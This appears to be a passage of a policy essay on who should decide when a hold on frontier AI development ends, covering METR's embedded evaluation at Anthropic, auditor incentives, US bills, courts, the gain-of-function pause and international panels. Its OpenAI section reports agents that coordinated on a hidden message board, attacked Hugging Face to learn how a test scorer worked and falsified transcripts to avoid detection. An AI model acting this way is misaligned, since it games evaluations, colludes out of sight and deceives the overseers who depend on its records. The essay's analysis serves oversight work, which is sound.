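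Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model designs, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Сизов (2026) reports these terms in a Ukrainian account of the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

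Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of work. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

METR had been working at Anthropic since August, and it published two reports on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed its early warning threshold. Readers of a company's risk report don't usually see an outside body with good access publicly question the company's judgment of its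 own threshold, as METR did here.

But they cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. The findings were also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen people.

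Protecting trade secrets from competitors is reasonable, but a body deciding whether to end a hold should receive the full report. Bank examiners handle the same problem by giving their findings to the regulator and keeping most of them from the public.

Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank must open its records to them, and their agencies can order it to stop a practice or remove its executives. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The complaint about authority is hard to dispute, and Amodei partly concedes it in his November essay by proposing that legislation should include embedded evaluators.

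Bank examiners have also failed despite their powers. About 110 of them were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but none was posted in the unit that lost more than $6 billion on bad trades that year. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Embedded evaluators at an AI company should therefore be free to choose which teams they visit, and the law should keep the hold in place while any serious finding is unresolved.

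### What METR could establish at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best recent test of what outsiders can learn about an AI company. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

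The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

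When OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and catch them. Some researched how to falsify those transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsified passages. This matters for exit conditions because a regulator would rely on the same kind of record.

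METR depended on OpenAI for nearly everything else. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs would be adequate. An official deciding whether to let OpenAI resume would need all three answers.

At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this it estimated that the agents in its data produced well over 95% of the message board's activity. This method let METR test whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts instead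 of taking the company's word, and other evaluators could copy it.

METR could not question the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The same model was behind most of the remaining 5% of the agents. METR caught several mistakes in the analysis and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled the evaluators. Using another developer's model would reduce that danger, if OpenAI were willing to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

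OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could say when OpenAI had removed something important. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an air crash without an invitation, subpoena records and choose its own questions. It relies on the manufacturer's engineers for technical help, but they work under its direction. Legislators could give AI investigators similar powers for incidents above a set level of severity.

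### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most private auditors have a more ordinary reason to be lenient. The company they judge chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when that changes, and published the results in 2013.

Gujarat required many factories to have a yearly pollution audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories and chose 233 of them at random for a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories without warning the auditor. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were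 accurate. The remaining 240 factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came more from their incentives than from their characters. The factories also cut emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

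A certifier of AI safety could copy much of this. A public body could assign an evaluator to each developer, and developers could pay a levy into a common fund. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests, or secretly plant faults in a model and see whether the first team found them. The organisers could then also reward accuracy, because they would know which faults had been planted.

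Suppose an evaluator would win a $20 million contract by writing a lenient report, and checks would expose the leniency one time in five. If the evaluator would then lose its licence and $150 million in future fees, the expected loss from leniency is $30 million, which is more than the contract is worth.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change helped most. Engineers can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but nobody can measure the chance that a model not yet trained will cause a catastrophe. Repeat checks could therefore reveal whether an evaluator had run its tests honestly, but not whether its final judgment was right. The dirtiest factories probably cleaned up because the regulator could punish them severely, so honest audits would have reduced emissions less if nobody had acted on them.

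Anthropic's current arrangements fall short of the Gujarat system. Anthropic itself chose Accenture, with which it had formed a joint group in 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which removes one incentive to please them, but it still needs those companies to invite it back.

### Can a certifier stay independent?

Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is a much smaller problem when the developer has to prove that a hold should end. METR had to keep OpenAI willing to cooperate because OpenAI could turn it away and keep working. Under such a hold, a developer that turned the certifier away would have to stay paused, just as a drug company that gives the FDA too little information doesn't get approval. The developer could still share only the records that make it look good, so certifiers would need random checks like METR's and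 the right to talk to employees without a manager present.

Close ties between evaluators and industry are harder to avoid. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. Public bodies have similar ties. The UK institute recruited its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from the industry.

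Research on whether such moves corrupt regulators is mixed. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more American bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks hired them more for their expertise than to reward leniency. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. American law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. An AI certifier could require a longer wait and pay its former staff during it. Refusing to hire anyone from the industry would be a mistake, since few other people know how to test these models.

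Political pressure may be the most immediate threat in the United States. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Elected leaders are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they should not be able to change a test result. If the institute no longer publishes its research, the public cannot tell whether they have changed one. Parliaments could require a certifier to publish its findings as soon as it sends them to ministers, and could give its head a fixed term. Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner suggests that a fixed term is weak protection on its own, so the duty to publish probably matters more.

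Even well-funded evaluators are short of expertise. CAISSI partnered with the company Scale on a recent test of chemical risks (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026), and Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. More money would help. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year, roughly four times the UK institute's 2025 budget. A levy on all frontier developers could raise as much without letting any of them choose its evaluator.

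A hold would also free some of the people a certifier needs, because researchers who could no longer build stronger models would have time to examine existing ones. Many would first have to sell their shares in the companies they would be judging.

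## Could legislatures or elected governments decide?

Elected politicians have a much better claim than evaluators to decide how much risk the public should accept. A certifier would also need legal authority to demand evidence or keep a developer paused, so a legislature has to act at some point. It is less obvious that the legislature should also decide when the hold ends.

### Three ways to use a legislature

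Legislatures usually write the exit conditions into law and leave an agency to apply them, as Congress did when it required "substantial evidence" for drugs and "adequate protection" for reactors. Those standards are vague, but precise ones can be worse. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In 1977 the FDA proposed a ban on the sweetener saccharin because large doses gave rats bladder cancer. Dieters and manufacturers protested, and Congress blocked the ban that November. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process that occurs in rats but not in people. Congress had written a test into law before scientists understood what it measured, and a law that named a particular AI benchmark would probably go out of date much faster.

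A legislature could instead require its own vote to end the hold. In the United States, this would take a new law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision unless both chambers pass a measure and the president has a chance to veto it. A president who wanted to keep the hold could therefore veto the bill, and just over a third of either chamber would be enough to sustain the veto.

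Congress can commit in advance to voting quickly. A 1982 law gave it 90 days to overrule a state's objection to a nuclear waste repository. In 2002, Nevada objected to the one planned at Yucca Mountain, and Congress overruled it within the deadline. The repository has never opened, because a later administration abandoned the project.

The remaining option is a hold that lapses unless the legislature renews it. An expiry date forces politicians to look at the evidence again, but a measure can still lapse despite broad support or be renewed despite evidence that it isn't needed. A US federal programme for security at chemical plants lapsed in July 2023, days after the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, because one senator objected to a quick Senate vote. In 2005, Swiss voters imposed a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. A national research programme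 reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment, but parliament has kept renewing the moratorium.

The American failure would be worse for an AI hold. If the hold had an expiry date, its opponents could end it by delaying a vote on renewal, without persuading anyone that resuming was safe.

### What politicians can judge

Evaluators could estimate how much another year of research would reduce the risk, which is half of the waiting test. But more tests could not settle Bostrom's and Carlsmith's disagreement over how much harm delay does. A legislature could settle it by setting an acceptable level of risk, or by telling an agency how to weigh people alive today against people who do not exist yet.

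In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders to let the government, instead of AI companies, set binding safety standards. This is a good argument for having politicians decide how safe models must be, but a weaker one for having them judge whether a particular model meets the standard.

Few politicians could judge when a hold on AI capability should end. Senator Adam Schiff has spent four years learning about AI from researchers and companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls himself "far from an expert" and doubts that all his colleagues have been studying AI as he has. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to explain such matters to its members, but closed it in 1995.

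Congress is also slow. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress can write bills quickly, as it did when the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft in June to a formal bill in July, but passing them takes much longer. Delay matters most when a legislature is trying to start a hold. A late vote to end one also does harm, though fairly little. On the invented figures used earlier, where a catastrophe is 500 times as bad as a year's delay, waiting six months for a vote would do as much harm as adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

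Lobbying is probably a bigger problem than delay. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours AI safeguards. So far the money has gone to both sides, but in a vote on whether every developer could resume, Anthropic might well want the same result as OpenAI. A single, predictable vote would also be easy for lobbyists to target.

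### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

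| Bill | Who tests the models | Who has to make the case | What the government could limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Private evaluators | The government, to block a model | Release |
| MONITOR | Private evaluators | The developer, to get approval | Release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer, to meet safety standards, and the government, to block a model | Release, use inside the company and the pace of development |

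Suppose again that a legislature will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that evaluators put a model's risk somewhere between 0.2% and 4%. MONITOR would keep the model off the market, because the developer could not show that the risk was low enough. The developer could probably release it under FRONTIER, which would require the government to show that the risk was too high.

The FRONTIER Act now has no binding federal safety standards. Its July text (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026), on Trahan's website, had a general standard, which defined acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is close to the benefit test, which on its own would let a developer proceed even when it would be better to wait for another year of research.

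*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, puts the maximum penalty in that version at $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, which would not deter a company that expected to earn billions by resuming early.

The July bill also left most of the work to an official whose post does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post, Under Secretary for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on licensing evaluators, their conflicts of interest, and when they lose their licences, and those rules would affect the outcome at least as much as anything Congress voted on.

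MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a capability hold would need to, but at a later stage. It requires approval to release a model, and by then the developer has trained it and may have been using it internally for months.

SAFE AI would apply earlier in development. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally, and the regulator could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. If the regulator could set the bound at zero, it could impose a hold, though developers would surely argue in court that Congress had authorised it to slow growth but not to stop it.

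The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the secretary used it in the first year, the developer might have to stop before there was a federal standard it could meet to resume.

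The FDA's procedure for clinical holds would suit all three bills when a company has repaired a blocked model and wants to release it, because the hold continues if the agency misses its deadline. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The institute notes that the agency's staffing would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be.

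The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models (Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). The department could respond quickly in an emergency, but restarting a model calls for technical assessment more than speed.

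### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in private. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

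The amounts of harm in the test are modest for a law about catastrophes, but the harm must also be "imminent," and that requirement makes the test hard to meet. A regulator that feared what a developer's next training run might produce could hardly show that the harm was about to happen, so the draft would be nearly useless for maintaining a hold.

The Commerce Department could not block a model by itself, either. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

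Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not require judges to consider the harm from leaving a model unblocked. Judges would still hear about that harm, because the department would have to prove it. But an explicit instruction to consider only the harm from delay would favour the developer in close cases.

Evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Gujarat experiment suggests he is right.

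There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, since a court could protect a company from officials who blocked its model out of spite. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". A right to a prompt appeal would give much the same protection as requiring a judge's approval beforehand. The official would block the model first, and it would stay blocked while judges considered whether the order was lawful.

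The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reported that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough.

Six weeks later, in his November essay, Amodei took a much stronger position. He would let the government block a model's training, not only its release, through a defined administrative process. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He adds that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued.

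An administrative process would let officials act before a court had heard the case, a large improvement on the October draft. The test would also change from imminent risk to unacceptable risk, and a regulator can say that a future model would pose an unacceptable risk. But unless Congress says how much risk is unacceptable, the officials running the process will decide that too.

### What the White House does now

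No US law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. In practice, the Trump administration has started giving it.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government before release, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The framework covers models with strong hacking skills. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the Treasury will help lead work on a classified benchmark that determines which models the framework covers.

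Soon afterwards, OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this bad news. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that this formalised government approval for frontier models.

"Formalised" seems too strong, because OpenAI complied with a request. The president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies, but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose a licence on private companies. The Supreme Court established this principle in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Developers still have reasons to agree, because the government is a large customer and controls exports and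 many of the permits that data centres need.

An arrangement like this can be fast, and it gave officials some influence over GPT-5.6 while Congress was still drafting bills. But nobody outside the government knows what the officials looked for or why they were satisfied. A developer that objected might also struggle to challenge the request in court, because judges generally review final decisions, not informal requests. A president could likewise end an AI hold by telephone, without publishing reasons.

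The executive branch continues to add requirements without new laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, the bill's main benefit would be to give approvals a legal basis that people could examine and dispute.

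### What judges would review

If Congress gave an agency authority over a hold, someone would almost certainly sue over the agency's decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges would normally check whether the agency had followed the law, considered the important evidence and explained its decision, rather than decide for themselves whether resuming was safe. If the agency had not done these things, they could overturn the decision as arbitrary.

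The government must give reasons for removing a safety rule as well as for imposing one. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts because it thought drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1983 because officials had not explained why they didn't just require airbags. An administration that ended an AI hold would similarly have to explain why it had rejected obvious alternatives, such as a partial hold.

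An agency that gave careful reasons would probably win in court whichever way it decided. In another 1983 case, about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Predicting how a model will behave before anyone has trained it fits that description well.

Judges defer much less to agencies on what a law means. Since a 2024 ruling, they have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. They might accept the agency's estimate that a model had a 0.5% chance of escaping, but reject its view that the law counted this as a "catastrophic risk". Congress can make such a rejection less likely by stating that the agency has discretion to define a term. It should also state plainly that the agency may stop AI development, because since 2022 the Supreme Court has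 refused to read powers of great economic importance into vague language.

Developers could sue more easily than the people they might endanger could. A company barred from resuming development would be losing money, which is enough to bring a case. Someone who feared a premature restart would have to show a concrete injury of their own. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on an abortion drug because the doctors who sued had shown no such injury. An agency worried about losing in court would therefore risk more by refusing a restart than by approving one.

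The choice between the bills also affects whether opponents can go to court. If a model needs approval, opponents can at least try to challenge the approval. If the government must act to block a model, opponents may have nothing to challenge when it does nothing, since judges ordinarily let agencies choose when to enforce the law.

A successful lawsuit could also end a hold by accident. Judges who find that an agency has explained a decision badly usually send it back to the agency, and they often cancel the decision in the meantime. The law should keep a hold in force until the agency has decided again. If officials never decide, a court can order them to, but it usually cannot tell them what to decide.

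### The pause on dangerous virus research

The US government once paused a line of research because it might cause a catastrophe, and later restarted it. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It asked scientists already receiving federal money for such work to stop voluntarily. Congress did not vote on the pause. The White House relied on the government's control over its own grants, so privately funded experiments could continue.

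The pause initially stopped 21 projects. Over the next three years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted ten of them, so the pause worked somewhat like the FDA's partial hold.

A board of scientific advisers studied what to do next, and the government paid a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's report, more than 1,000 pages long, mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of the experiments were risky enough to need extra oversight.

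In January 2017 the White House told agencies that they could lift the pause once they had adopted a suitable review process. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted one that December, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, 38 months after it began. Officials would review each proposal to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus and ask whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely.

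So the hold could end once a procedure existed. Nobody had shown that the riskiest experiments were safe, and the assessment had not tried to. This was defensible, because the experiments differed greatly and the board had found that most did not need to stop. A general finding that "the research is safe" would have made little sense. But it meant that safety depended on how well the procedure worked.

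The review process worked poorly in some respects. The department reviewed only a few projects in the first five years and kept the reviewers' names secret. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule for deciding which proposals needed review was too vague.

Officials had already struggled to decide what the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which the agency was funding through EcoHealth Alliance. It told the group to stop and report back if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. The NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one altered virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. The episode shows how much can depend on an official's reading of a definition, and on researchers' willingness to report results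 that might stop their own work.

In May 2025, Trump ordered a new pause on federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order covered many more kinds of microbe than the 2014 pause and came the day before a stricter review policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect. The new pause was to last at least until the White House science office wrote a replacement policy, which it had 120 days to do. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The science office missed its September deadline, and the pause continued because the replacement policy was unfinished.

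A new president could bring back the virus pause because the viruses were in freezers and the scientists still needed federal grants. A president who distrusted an earlier decision to end an AI hold could stop new training runs but might not be able to recall a model that had already escaped.

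## Could an international scientific panel or treaty body decide?

The main argument for giving the decision to an international body is that if one government ends a hold and a model then escapes, the model could harm people in countries that had no say. Two international groups already assess the science of AI, but neither has any power over developers. Bodies that could keep a hold in place or end it exist only in draft plans.

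### Two bodies that assess

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments, civil society and international organisations. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Their terms run until February 2029.

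The panel's task is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement while staying out of politics (*Preliminary Report*, 2026), so it can publish a report without settling a dispute. According to UN News (2026), the panel is not a regulator and will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments wanted the UN to supply only administrative help and stay out of the panel's findings, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, still find it unclear how the panel secures or demonstrates its independence. This is a modest weakness while the panel only writes reports, but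 it would be serious if a favourable report could allow hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of AI development to proceed, because companies and governments would then fight over every appointment.

Governments commissioned the older International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. FoxxeLabs' *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists more than 100 experts, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD as contributors to this year's edition. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers control the text, so no government can weaken it. Governments do not have to accept its conclusions. FoxxeLabs calls the report a global scientific consensus, which is too strong for a text that its contributors do not vote on. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

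Neither group could end a hold, because neither has legal authority over any developer. An official also could not learn from a yearly survey of what researchers know about AI whether a particular company can safely train a model above a particular ceiling.

### How the climate panel agrees its text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gets governments to commit themselves to its findings. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. Delegates from up to 195 member governments then go through the short summary line by line and approve it by consensus. The scientists are in the room and can reject wording that the chapters do not support. If the delegates cannot reach consensus, the panel must explain the differing views and, if a government asks, record them.

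This procedure makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but it also lets a few governments delay or soften it. In 1995, after long arguments in Madrid, delegates agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". The panel did not call that influence "unequivocal" until 2021. Governments had signed the UN climate convention in 1992, so they did not need a scientific consensus to begin acting. If a hold on AI capability can end only after scientists reach a consensus, it might last a long time.

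Approval by consensus would also let rivals interfere. A government could block a warning because its companies wanted to resume, or block an all-clear because its companies were behind. The hold would continue until there was an all-clear, so the procedure would in effect put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to resume.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a less demanding rule before the UN panel existed. An advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds vote, and the report could include notes of dissent. The voting rule would stop one member from blocking publication, and the notes would let policymakers see whether the dissenters were a few isolated critics or most of the specialists in one field.

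The IPCC's practice of assigning probabilities to words would be worth copying under any voting rule. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "virtually certain" means at least 99%. Applied to a capability hold, these definitions show how weak reassuring language can be, because a finding that development was "virtually certain" to be safe would still allow a 1% chance of catastrophe.

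### What "broad scientific consensus" could mean

The Statement on Superintelligence makes "broad scientific consensus" a condition for lifting its prohibition, but whether experts appear to agree can depend on the question they are asked. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Asked about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform humans at every task, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the other 62% gave a lower chance. If a majority counts as a consensus and "safe" means a risk below 10%, researchers had already met the condition in 2023. But the median answer was 5%, so they would not have met it if the typical expert had to put the risk below 1%.

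The choice of experts matters just as much. Engineers at AI companies know the most about current models, but many own shares that would rise if work resumed. Researchers who specialise in AI risk often chose the field because they already thought the danger was high. Excluding both groups would lose much of the relevant knowledge, so it would be better to include both and publish how each group voted.

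The share of members who must agree can also decide the result. Suppose a panel has 40 members, and each has a 5% chance of objecting even when the evidence for safety is good. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If only 36 of the 40 must agree, the chance of approval is about 95%. Real experts influence one another, so the gap would be smaller, but requiring unanimity would still give the most stubborn member a lot of power.

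In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers having governments ask such a council for an overall forecast, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might reject the answer because they also care about other harms, such as mass unemployment, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts. Finke expects some governments would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to sign the agreement.

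A narrower approach would be to list technical problems in advance, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the limits once researchers had solved them. One candidate is a method for proving mathematically that an AI system meets stated safety requirements. People can agree much more easily on whether a proof is correct than on a forecast. But a correct proof covers only the requirements someone wrote down, and nobody knows how to express "does not seek power" in a form that a computer can check, so a list of solved problems would be good evidence for a council but a poor substitute for its judgment.

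### Why rivals need a shared ending

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a hold bound only American developers, they could therefore lose their lead in well under a year. Lifland wants a slowdown much longer than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

If two countries share a hold but each decides separately when to end it, the less cautious country decides for both, because the other will not stay paused while its rival advances. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous restart, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance of a false approval is 19% if either can end the hold, but 1% if both must agree. Requiring both to agree also blocks more safe restarts. If each government has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe restart, it would be blocked 51% of the time when both must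 agree, compared with 9% when either approval is enough. Both governments would probably rely on much of the same evidence, so their mistakes would overlap and the difference between the two rules would be smaller than in this example.

A shared ending also needs a realistic date, because a shared pause becomes harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing while everyone complies, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that starts cheating can overtake the frozen frontier. In a made-up example, a secret project started when the pause begins would need 24 months to build a decisive system, and the computing power available to it doubles every year. If twice the computing power halves the time, a project started after one year would need 12 months, and one started after two years would need 6. If the other side needs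 six months to detect the project and respond, the pause becomes unsafe after about two years, even if nobody has cheated by then.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before any agreement, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Someone would have to judge the intentions of China's leaders, which may be harder than judging a model. American officials who wanted to resume would have a strong incentive to decide early that the talks had failed.

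### How China responded

Amodei wrote in his September essay that worldwide pacing would need China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

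Two days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for AI development that is open to all, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Donald Trump also objected, arguing that slowing down would let China catch up.

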